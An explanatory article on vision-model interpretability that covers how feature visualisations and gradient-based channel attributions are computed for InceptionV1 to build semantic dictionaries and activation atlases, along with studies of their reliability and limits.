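# Semantic dictionaries and activation atlases: pairing pictures of neurons with their contributions to a vision model's decision

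## Layers, channels and the question of why an image got its label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixels and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, whose internal numbers come from training on labelled examples. No programmer writes the rules, so when a network labels a photograph "Labrador retriever", reading its code doesn't reveal why.

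Semantic dictionaries and activation atlases help explain why a vision model gave an image its label. A semantic dictionary pairs each detector inside the network with a picture of what excites it. Adding a score for how much each detector contributed to the label turns the dictionary into an explanation of a single decision. An activation atlas takes one internal state from each of about a million images, averages groups of them, pairs each average with a picture, and arranges the pictures on a map. Semantic dictionaries first appeared in 2018 and activation atlases in 2019, both in the online journal *Distill*.

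### From pixels to logits

The original work on both tools studies one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented it as an entry to that year's ImageNet contest, in which teams trained on about 1.2 million photographs and sorted new ones into 1,000 classes. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image, and its top five guesses did not include the right class for 6.67% of the images. A single network with one crop, which is closer to what the two tools examine, had an error rate of 10.07% by the same measure.

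The convolutional network receives an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A detector works on one small patch at a time. It multiplies the numbers in the patch by weights learned in training, adds up the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the detector's activation at that patch, which is larger when the patch matches the weights better. The network applies the same weights at every position, so one detector produces a grid of activations. A detector applied this way is called a channel. A layer is a stack of channels, and the next layer applies its own detectors to patches of that stack instead of pixels.

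Each main layer of InceptionV1 runs detectors of three patch sizes side by side, along with a path that pools neighbouring values, and joins all the outputs into one stack. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) treats each of these groups as a single layer and uses the names mixed3a to mixed5b. The grid sizes and channel counts below come from the specification by Szegedy and colleagues, and the last column gives their product.

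| Layer | Positions | Channels | Activations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 103,488 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 163,072 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 40,768 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |

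Deeper layers have fewer positions, and each position depends on a larger part of the image. According to Google Research's short blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017), channels respond to edges in the early layers, then to textures, patterns and finally parts of objects. In the atlases of Carter and colleagues, mixed3b holds mostly textures and simple patterns, mixed4c holds things like eyes, leaves and water that many classes share, and mixed5b comes close to the output classes.

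After mixed5b little remains to compute. The network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its 49 positions and then takes, for every class, a weighted sum of those averages. Writing A[x, y, k] for the activation of channel k at position (x, y), the score of class c is

logit(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(c, k) × (mean of A[x, y, k] over all positions)

where the weights w and the constant b again come from training. This score is the logit. A final step, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one.

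The difference between logits and probabilities matters when explaining a model's decision. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given all the evidence. A class can therefore gain probability without gaining evidence. Suppose there were only two classes, with logits of 5 for "Labrador retriever" and 3 for "tiger cat". Softmax gives the Labrador 88%. If the cat's logit falls to 1, the Labrador rises to 98%, although the evidence for a Labrador has not changed. The logit is therefore the better measure for finding which detectors supported the Labrador label.

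### The activation cube

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) represents one layer's activations on one image as a cube. Two of its axes are the horizontal and vertical position in the image, and the third is the channel. Each cell holds one activation. The cube for layer mixed4d is 14 cells wide, 14 high and 528 deep.

Slicing the layer's activations by position gives an activation vector, which holds the values of all 528 channels at one place in the image and describes that patch in terms of every detector the layer has. Slicing by channel gives a 14 × 14 grid that shows where in the image one detector responded and how strongly. A single cell is the activation of one detector at one place.

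Researchers use "neuron" both for a whole channel and for one of its cells. Where they give no position, the word should be read as the channel.

Each way of cutting up the activations has a drawback. Adding up the importance of everything at one position can show that the upper left of the image mattered, but not which detectors were responsible. Adding up over a channel can show that the detector for floppy ears mattered, but not where it responded. Single cells keep both kinds of information, but mixed4d alone has a hundred thousand of them, too many for anyone to read. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* discusses this problem at length and also tries less regular cuts, which group channels and positions that tend to be active together.

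### Two questions about a channel

To understand why an image got its label, a reader needs to know what each channel responds to and how much it mattered for that image. Feature visualisation addresses the first question by synthesising an image that strongly excites the channel, and attribution addresses the second by dividing an output among the parts that produced it. *Feature Visualization* describes these as the two main threads of the field and warns that the vocabulary had not settled, with some papers using "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

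The standard demonstration image is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, which InceptionV1 can reasonably score as "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". The most common form of attribution for such an image is a saliency map, a heatmap that marks the pixels with the most influence on one class. If the map for "Labrador retriever" is bright over the puppy's head, the model may have relied on channels for ears, snouts, short yellow fur or dark round eyes, and the map does not show which. It also does not show how much any one channel contributed, because it merges the effects of all channels into a single heatmap.

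*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples suggesting that this problem is not limited to dog photographs. For a classifier that estimates people's ages, heatmaps for three faces from different age groups all highlighted the eye region. Only analysis by channel distinguished the young child's large irises from the wrinkles around the oldest person's eyes. For a bird classifier, the heatmaps nearly always highlighted the head or upper body, regardless of species. Achtibat and colleagues were arguing for their own method, but the examples do not depend on it, because a heatmap that is much the same for different answers cannot explain any one of them.

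*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also argues that pixels are a poor unit of explanation, because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours and shifts with brightness and contrast. It further objects that a saliency map covers only one class at a time, while the interesting question about the puppy and the kitten is why one label scored higher than the other.

A picture of a neuron has the reverse limitation. The synthesised image for one of InceptionV1's channels resembles a floppy ear, which gives a usable answer to what the channel responds to. This is more helpful than being told that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a blog post also called *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, give as an example of information even experts cannot use. But the picture is the same for every photograph, so it does not show whether the channel was active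 on a particular one, or whether its activity changed the score for "Labrador retriever". Olah and Satyanarayan concede that their group's work the previous year went no further than such pictures.

A channel's activation alone does not explain why an image got its label. Achtibat and colleagues found that the examples that activate a channel most are not always the ones for which the network uses it most. A measure of contribution must account for both how active the channel is and how the logit responds to it.

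Together, the picture and the contribution support a statement that neither supports alone: a channel that responds to floppy ears was active on this photograph and raised the score for "Labrador retriever" by a given amount. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues call their interfaces speculative and name the conditions they need to work. Neurons must keep a fairly consistent meaning from image to image, and the picture must show that meaning. They had already found neurons without a consistent meaning, such as one that responds to both cats and cars. The attribution method must also be sound, and they acknowledged research that found many such methods unreliable.

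### One image or the whole model

A local explanation, such as a heatmap, covers one output on one image. Global explanations describe how the model behaves over many images. Pictures of neurons are global because they concern what the model has learned in general, but a collection of them does not show how the model uses its channels. A semantic dictionary with contributions uses these global pictures to produce a local explanation.

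A global explanation is also useful because some faults are hard to spot one image at a time. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesised images to match a network's dumbbell class, and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They guessed that the training data had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A correctly labelled photograph of a weightlifter would have given no hint of this. More generally, Carter and colleagues compare inspecting activations image by image to mapping a forest by inspecting single trees, and they offer the activation atlas as an overview.

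### How the tools came about

The idea of drawing what a neuron responds to is older than the networks it is now applied to. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, started from random pixels and adjusted them step by step to increase the activation of one unit, a technique they named activation maximisation. They trained small networks on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 × 12, and were surprised that nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned to image classification models and also covered saliency maps. In June 2015 Mordvintsev and colleagues published the swirling, animal-filled images that became famous as DeepDream, the name of the code Google released soon afterwards. *Feature Visualization* followed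 in November 2017 with a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet. In March 2018 *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined those pictures with attribution and introduced the term "semantic dictionary". In March 2019 Carter and colleagues extended the approach from single images to a million activations at once.

### Is InceptionV1 typical?

By 2018 InceptionV1 was four years old and no longer the most accurate classifier. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used it because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why. That is a sensible way to choose a model for a demonstration, but the published examples therefore come from one selected for being easy to interpret.

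*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared GoogLeNet with eight other networks. Crowd workers studied images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. When the images they studied were real photographs, the workers were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

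With synthesised pictures (the kind that semantic dictionaries use), however, the best of the newer networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which significantly beat every model except GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers had tuned the methods for making such pictures mainly on GoogLeNet. Some of its apparent clarity may therefore come from that tuning.

The ranking is less secure than it looked in 2023. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task for two of the nine models, replacing the strongly exciting images with middling ones that carry almost no information. Participants should have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% on the ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, apparently because they could rule out an answer from the weakly exciting images alone. The order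 of the two models reverses when their scores are measured against these baselines.

Colin and colleagues then ran a test without that shortcut, in which people had to click where a feature would respond in a new image. Against a chance level of 50, a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, and four general-purpose models of similar size (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) scored between 71 and 80. So the newer and more versatile models were harder to read than an ordinary classifier. GoogLeNet was not in the comparison, and it is still unclear how much of its readability would carry over to such models.

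## How the picture of a neuron is made

Feature visualisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts an image until a chosen channel responds strongly to it. The basic procedure has changed little since Erhan and colleagues described activation maximisation in 2009. Most later work has tried to make the resulting images recognisable to people.

### From noise to a picture

The procedure in *Feature Visualization* starts with an image of random noise and repeats four steps:

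1. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer and read off the channel's activations.
2. Work back from there to the image and calculate, for every pixel value, how much the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. Together these numbers form the gradient.
3. Change each pixel value a little in whichever direction raises the activation.
4. Return to the first step with the changed image.

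Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write one round as

x ← x + η × ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the activation and η is the step size. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, the gradient has 150,528 entries. Training uses the same kind of calculation, except that there the changes go into the weights. The procedure needs no photographs. It may also miss the best possible image, because it settles on one that no small change would improve.

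The quantity f depends on what the researcher wants to see. It can be one cell of the activation cube, a whole channel, a whole layer (which gives DeepDream images) or a class score. Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* use a channel. Every position in the channel counts towards f, so the same motif often appears many times across the picture.

Maximising a class's logit gave better pictures of it than maximising its probability, perhaps because the probability also rises when evidence for other classes falls. *Feature Visualization* adds that softmax may be harder to optimise through, and does not settle which explanation is right.

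### Why the plain result looks like noise

On their own, these steps produce an image full of fine, meaningless speckle, yet the channel responds to it strongly. Tuning the step size does not remove the speckle. After many steps, some of what the channel really detects becomes visible, but the speckle still dominates.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. If each of 150,000 pixel values can add only 0.0001 to the activation, changing all of them adds 15, although no single change means anything to a viewer. Also, nothing in the four steps favours images that a camera could have taken. Photographs consist mostly of broad shapes and smooth shading, but Zhu and Cangelosi note that the gradient often points towards fine detail.

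The network's architecture also contributes to the speckle. Some layers skip positions as they move across the image, and pooling layers merge neighbouring values. Both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels, and repeated steps build that pattern into the image. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the cause but says nobody fully understands the effect. The speckle also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong label.

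### What the regularisers do

A regulariser is any extra rule that steers the process towards more natural images. The simplest ones suppress fine detail directly, either by subtracting a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image slightly after each step. Both methods remove speckle, but they also weaken real edges, which are also fine detail.

Another method is to randomly shift the image by a few pixels, resize it slightly and rotate it by a few degrees before computing the gradient at each step. Speckle excites a channel only if each dot falls on exactly the right pixel, so a change that helped in one step is useless in the next. A floppy ear still excites the channel after a shift of five pixels, so the changes that draw it accumulate. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, scalings of up to 5% either way, rotations of up to 5 degrees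 and a second shift of up to 8 pixels, over 2,560 steps.

With Fourier parameterisation, the program uses the gradient to adjust the strength and position of wave patterns instead of pixel values. Any image is a sum of such waves, from broad gradations of light to very fine stripes. The program also rescales the waves so that a step of a given size changes the broad ones much more than the fine ones, roughly in proportion to their strength in photographs. A similar correction separates the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

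This change does not affect which images are possible or which of them is best, but the search takes a different path from noise and so ends at a different image. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the Fourier version only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Even with every other regulariser switched off, it seemed to reduce the speckle, and the best pictures came from combining it with the random transformations.

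The strongest regularisers are learned priors, which are generative models trained on real images that restrict the search to pictures resembling photographs. They produce the most realistic pictures, but these are also the least trustworthy because it is unclear how much of each picture came from the prior rather than the network. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gives the example of a face, which may reflect only what the generative model learned about faces.

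### Several pictures for one channel

One run gives one picture, and a channel may respond to more than that picture shows. For channel 143 of mixed4a, the standard picture contained eyes and downward curves, as if the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* then produced several pictures at once, with an added term that favours differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel mostly responds to fur. Real images that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

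The diversity term compares the pictures by their textures. For each picture, the program computes a table G whose entry for channels i and j is

G(i, j) = Σ over positions (x, y) of A[x, y, i] × A[x, y, j]

A table entry is large if its two channels tend to be active in the same places, wherever those are. For each pair of pictures, the program computes the cosine similarity of their tables, which is 1 when the tables are proportional. It subtracts the sum of these similarities from the objective. Two pictures of the same fur in different places would score as near duplicates.

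This pressure can bring in unrelated things, such as stray eyes, and can make pictures differ in unnatural ways. For a channel that responds to balls, it does not neatly put a football in one picture and a tennis ball in another. It does expose channels with no single meaning, such as channel 55 of mixed4e, whose pictures showed cats, foxes and cars.

### From one channel to a direction

Channels rarely act alone, so drawing combinations of them is useful. A direction v is a list, as long as the layer's activation vector h, that gives the desired proportion of each channel. For a single channel, v has a 1 for that channel and zeros elsewhere. To draw v, the program maximises the dot product h·v, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" channel to a "mosaic" channel gave a black and white mosaic.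 Random directions also often gave readable pictures, but less often than single channels did.

A weakness of the dot product is that it measures only activation along v. Suppose a layer has two channels and v = (1, 0), which selects the first channel. An image with h = (4, 4) scores 4, and an image with h = (3.5, 0) scores 3.5. The program ranks the first image higher, although half of that image's activation is in the second channel.

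*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore uses an objective that gives more weight to the angle between h and v:

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula equals the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v, which is 1 when h points along v and falls as the angle grows. With n = 0, it is the plain dot product. With n = 1, the image with h = (4, 4) scores 4² / √32, or about 2.83. The image with h = (3.5, 0) still scores 3.5, which is now the higher score.

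| h | Angle to v | Dot product (n = 0) | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 45° | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| (3.5, 0) | 0° | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Doubling h doubles the score for any n, so the objective still favours strong responses. This matters for the atlas, where v is an average of real activation vectors and the picture should show the whole mixture in the right proportions. Synthesising an image to match such a vector is called feature inversion.

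Carter and colleagues also found that whitening the activations improved the pictures, though they did not fully understand why. Whitening rescales the activation vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, and no combination of channels dominates just because its values vary widely.

### Synthetic pictures and dataset examples

A much simpler way to see what a channel responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep those that activate it most. These dataset examples are real, varied and easy to recognise. They can also show what activates the channel moderately or hardly at all, whereas optimisation generally produces examples of only one extreme.

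The drawback of photographs is that each contains many things at once. If a channel for birds' beaks responds to twenty photographs that all contain grass, it is unclear from them whether the grass matters. In a synthetic picture, everything except what the regularisers add is there because it raised the channel's activation. For example, the arms in the 2015 dumbbell pictures appeared because they raised the score for "dumbbell", whereas photographs would have contained arms whether or not they affected the score.

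Cropping narrows the gap a little, because a crop leaves out most of the surroundings, and it is sometimes necessary. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned features. Many early-layer features responded to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so viewers could learn very little from the whole image. Showing the most strongly activating patches worked better.

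Methods for picturing a neuron lie on a scale from no regularisation to dataset examples. Unregularised pictures depend only on the network and are unreadable. Stronger regularisation makes the pictures look more like photographs, but it also introduces the accidental associations found in photographs. Newer methods can be judged by where they fall on this scale.

### Methods for larger networks and transformers

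The 2017 recipe worked less well on later networks. Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy called MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). Each wave in the Fourier description has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its crests fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and adjusts only the phases. The process can then move the fine stripes but cannot strengthen them, which prevents speckle from dominating the picture.

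*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes MACO as the first method to produce usable pictures for large modern networks without relying on a learned image model. In Fel and colleagues' own user study, however, the vision transformer was still harder to interpret than the convolutional networks ResNet50 and VGG16.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the synthetic image to 50 real reference images instead of maximising the activation. For a class, these are random photographs of that class, and for a channel inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most. The program records how the activations of each channel in several layers are distributed over the positions of the reference images. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution.

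The program compares two distributions by sorting both lists of activations and matching the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. It tries to reduce the loss, which is the average squared difference between the matched values. Suppose a channel has the values 9, 0, 0, 0 at four positions of a typical reference image. A synthetic image that repeats the motif everywhere has 9, 9, 9, 9. Activation maximisation would score the synthetic image higher than the reference, but VITAL gives it a loss of 60.75. An image with the motif once, in any position, has a loss of zero.

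Matching alone would also copy irrelevant background, such as the grass around a bird. For channels inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the channel under study.

Görgün and colleagues tested the class pictures by showing them to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which CLIP's first guess was the intended class. "Fourier" is the 2017 recipe. The photographs are ones the network itself had classified correctly.

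| Pictures made for | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.73 | 12.87 | 66.62 | 69.11 |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 1.67 | 3.93 | 68.17 | 64.78 |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | 10.30 | 17.53 | 55.97 | 65.83 |

Even the network used to make the pictures often misclassified those made with the older methods. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 29% of its MACO pictures and 99.9% of its VITAL pictures. It classified MACO's "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with coral reef as the second-ranked class. VITAL also did better in a study with 58 participants. It still had trouble with complicated scenes, and some of its transformer pictures, including those for "scorpion" and "water snake", did not clearly show the class.

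Part of these large gains in readability comes from the reference photographs. A picture built to match photographs of a class will contain what those photographs have in common, and the network may use only some of it. Görgün and colleagues' ordinary picture for "agaric", for example, shows a whole mushroom. When they added relevance scores, only the cap and the colour of the spores remained, which they took to be what the network relies on. They describe a trade-off between what people find easy to understand and what is faithful to the model, and for classes they chose the more readable version. The version with relevance scores would be better for explaining a decision, though it is less attractive.

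Zhu and Cangelosi applied the 2017 approach to the hidden layers of a transformer, ViT-B/16. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each by a vector, which it updates using the vectors of all the other patches. Zhu and Cangelosi treated one entry of these vectors as a channel and combined its values over all patches. The pictures for early layers showed fine dots and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns were complex and spread over the whole image. The pictures for output classes were more diffuse than those from three convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image, but they compared the pictures by eye, and the difference could also arise because the method suits convolutional networks better.

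### Stronger than any photograph

Maximisation tends to produce exaggerated images. Bladon and Bent optimised images to raise the activity that a model called TRIBE v2 predicted in chosen brain regions. TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from the internal activations of other networks, in this case a 40-layer video transformer. For the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, all five runs produced images with facial features. The best image raised the predicted activity to 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face. The comparison used only one photograph, and neither value was measured in a brain.

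An image like this shows the features the model associates with the region, more concentrated than in any photograph. The colour version scored 0.343, slightly higher than the grey one, but Bladon and Bent preferred the grey one because part of the colour version's score came from speckle.

Synthetic pictures don't always excite a channel more than photographs do. On 90 inner channels of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic pictures with the 50 photographs that excited each channel most. MACO's pictures excited the channel more than a photograph did in about 26% of comparisons, the 2017 recipe's in 31% and VITAL's in 56%. Oddly, the two methods designed to maximise activation did worst, though their settings may have put them at a disadvantage.

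### Pictures that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which a unit's picture has nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. In InceptionV1, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because the synthetic images start as noise. When the input is a photograph, the altered "feather" unit responds to feathers as before. During feature visualisation, it passes on the signal of a different unit, and the resulting picture shows, for example, a doughnut.

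Giving every unit in the last layer the picture of another class lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second construction, which needed no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same picture and left the accuracy unchanged.

Nobody builds ordinary networks this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. If the synthetic picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

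This is the most serious evidence against the pictures, because it concerns the same network and recipe as the original semantic dictionaries. Its scope is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since the test used pictures of output classes, for which the correct answer is known. A semantic dictionary mostly uses pictures of channels in the middle layers, and the test does not show whether those take an equally unusual route. VITAL should do better on such a test because it matches activations in earlier layers to those of photographs, but a good score would be weaker evidence because the method optimises for something close to what the test measures.

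Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well such pictures can predict a unit's activation. Suppose a reader knows the images that excite a unit most and least, along with the activation for each, and wants to predict the activation for a new image. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. No way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another function with the same two extremes that behaves differently in between. For example, a unit whose picture shows a floppy ear may respond to nothing else, or almost as strongly to car doors.

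The result holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions, such as convex ones. For these functions, the reader cannot even reliably tell whether the new activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Reliable prediction is possible only under very strong assumptions, for instance that the unit is a straight-line function of a single number.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible images, including ones no camera would produce. It rules out a guarantee that the pictures are right, but does not establish how often they are right about ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualisation useful for exploring a network. They advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis and recommend always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples.

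Later work supports the advice about dataset examples. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone can make a synthetic picture misleading without changing the network's architecture, while the real images that excite the feature most still reveal what it detects. An auditor who looked only at synthetic pictures could therefore be misled about a network whose design looks normal. Real examples are a useful check, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that a determined developer can manipulate those too.

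## How a channel's contribution to a decision is computed

Semantic dictionaries and activation atlases both score a channel's contribution to a class by multiplying the channel's activation by the gradient of the class's logit, which is the rate at which the logit changes as that activation rises. This calculation follows gradients back only to the layer under study, whereas feature visualisation follows them back to the pixels.

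### Activation times gradient

Write h(x, y, k) for the activation of channel k at position (x, y) on one photograph. The later layers turn all of this layer's activations into a logit for class c. If each activation changes by a small amount Δh(x, y, k), the logit changes by approximately

Δlogit(c) ≈ Σ Δh(x, y, k) × ∂logit(c)/∂h(x, y, k)

where the sum runs over all positions and channels. This is a linear approximation, because it treats the later layers as a weighted sum with the gradient's entries as the weights.

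To find what channel k contributed, suppose that it had been silent on this photograph. Each of its activations would have been zero instead of h(x, y, k), and the approximation predicts that the logit would have been lower by

contribution(k, c) = Σ over positions of h(x, y, k) × ∂logit(c)/∂h(x, y, k)

A channel with zero activation contributes nothing, however large its gradient. Activations in InceptionV1 are never negative, so a channel's contribution is negative only if the gradient is negative at some position where the channel is active. A channel with a negative contribution counts as evidence against the class.

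The same terms can also be summed over all channels at one position to give that position's contribution, which *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* computes for each activation vector. The terms take little computation, since one backward pass through the network yields all 103,488 of them for one class at mixed4d.

### Labrador retriever or tiger cat

Suppose three channels respond to the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, each at a single position. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

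| Channel | Activation | Gradient, Labrador | Gradient, tiger cat | Contribution, Labrador | Contribution, tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| Snout | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |

The snout channel is by far the most active, so it would top a list sorted by activation. But it raises both logits by 2, so it doesn't affect which of the two classes scores higher. The floppy ear channel contributes most to the Labrador's lead, and the fur channel shifts the difference slightly toward the cat.

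The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so one contribution can be subtracted from the other. The last column therefore gives each channel's contribution to the difference between the Labrador and cat logits. Softmax makes the ratio of the two probabilities *e* raised to that difference. Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* displays such scores as "net evidence". These scores depend on which classes are compared. For example, the snout might count heavily in the Labrador's favour against "bathtub".

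Real values look similar. A notebook for Lucid, the code library released with the original article, divides the mixed4d activations for a picture of a dog and a cat into six groups of cells that tend to be active together. It then multiplies each group's activations by the gradient of the logit. The table lists the groups from left to right across the image. Differences were calculated before rounding.

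| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

Group 4, like the invented snout, supports both classes almost equally. Group 3 lowers both logits but lowers the cat's more, so it helps the Labrador in this comparison even though it is evidence against a Labrador.

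### Exact at the last layer, approximate before it

At mixed5b the rule involves no approximation, because the logit is already a weighted sum of channel averages. Raising any one activation by 1 raises the logit by w(c, k)/49, whatever the other activations are. The contribution of channel k is then

Σ over positions of h(x, y, k) × w(c, k)/49 = w(c, k) × (mean of h(x, y, k) over all positions)

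A channel's contribution is its term in the formula for the logit. The 1,024 contributions add up to the logit minus the constant b(c), which belongs to no channel. Setting a channel's activation to zero would lower the logit by exactly that channel's contribution.

In earlier layers, the gradient is no longer the same for every photograph. Mixed4e, a pooling layer, mixed5a and mixed5b lie between mixed4d and the logits. Their detectors replace negative sums with zero, and pooling keeps only the largest of several values. The gradient stays constant as long as no later detector switches on or off and no other value becomes the largest. Silencing a whole channel can easily cause such changes, which the gradient at the original activations doesn't reflect.

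A channel's contribution at mixed4d, divided by 100, is the change in the logit from turning the channel up by 1% at every position. If the contribution is 6, such an increase adds 0.06 to the logit. This interpretation is exact only for small changes, so concluding that removing the channel entirely would lower the logit by 6 is an extrapolation.

Contributions are also less informative in layers closer to the input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that in the early layers, average contributions are very small and the top classes are fairly arbitrary, because a texture gives little information about the class without its surroundings.

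Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, also multiplies activations by gradients, but it first averages each channel's gradient over all positions. At mixed5b the averaging changes nothing, since the gradient is the same everywhere. At mixed4d it would give the same score to two equally strong floppy-ear responses, one on the puppy's head and one on a cushion, even if only the one on the head affected the logit. The atlas avoids this problem by keeping a separate gradient for each position, but this makes the scores more sensitive to noise.

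### Smoothing the gradient of max pooling

Much of that noise comes from max pooling. InceptionV1 shrinks its grids by keeping only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 window and moving the window two positions at a time. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest activation, and a neighbour that was almost as active gets none. The windows also overlap unevenly, so a position away from the edges can lie in one, two or four of them. This helps to produce the same checkerboard pattern that is a problem in feature visualisation.

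*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore relaxes the gradient when it maps contributions by position. Each window shares the gradient among its positions in proportion to their activations, and a further step cancels the checkerboard pattern. This changes only the backward calculation, so the network's logits stay the same. For example, if a window holds activations of 5, 4 and 1 and six zeros, and a gradient of 2 arrives from the next layer, proportional sharing gives the three active positions 1, 0.8 and 0.2 and the others zero.

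| Activation | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary contribution | Relaxed gradient | Relaxed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The relaxed version gives a smoother map and assigns some credit to the activation of 4. However, its contributions add up to 8.4 instead of 10, so they no longer describe the exact effect of a small change. The relaxation is less necessary for sums over a whole channel, because pooling works on each channel separately and the relaxation moves credit only between neighbouring positions in the same channel. The Lucid figures above use the ordinary gradient.

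Some apparent noise in the gradient may be real. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) studied the checkerboard pattern left in the gradient by convolutions that skip every other position. They removed it by averaging four shifted copies of the gradient, then checked the heatmaps with two tests. The deletion test greys out pixels in order of supposed importance and measures how quickly the class score falls. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order.

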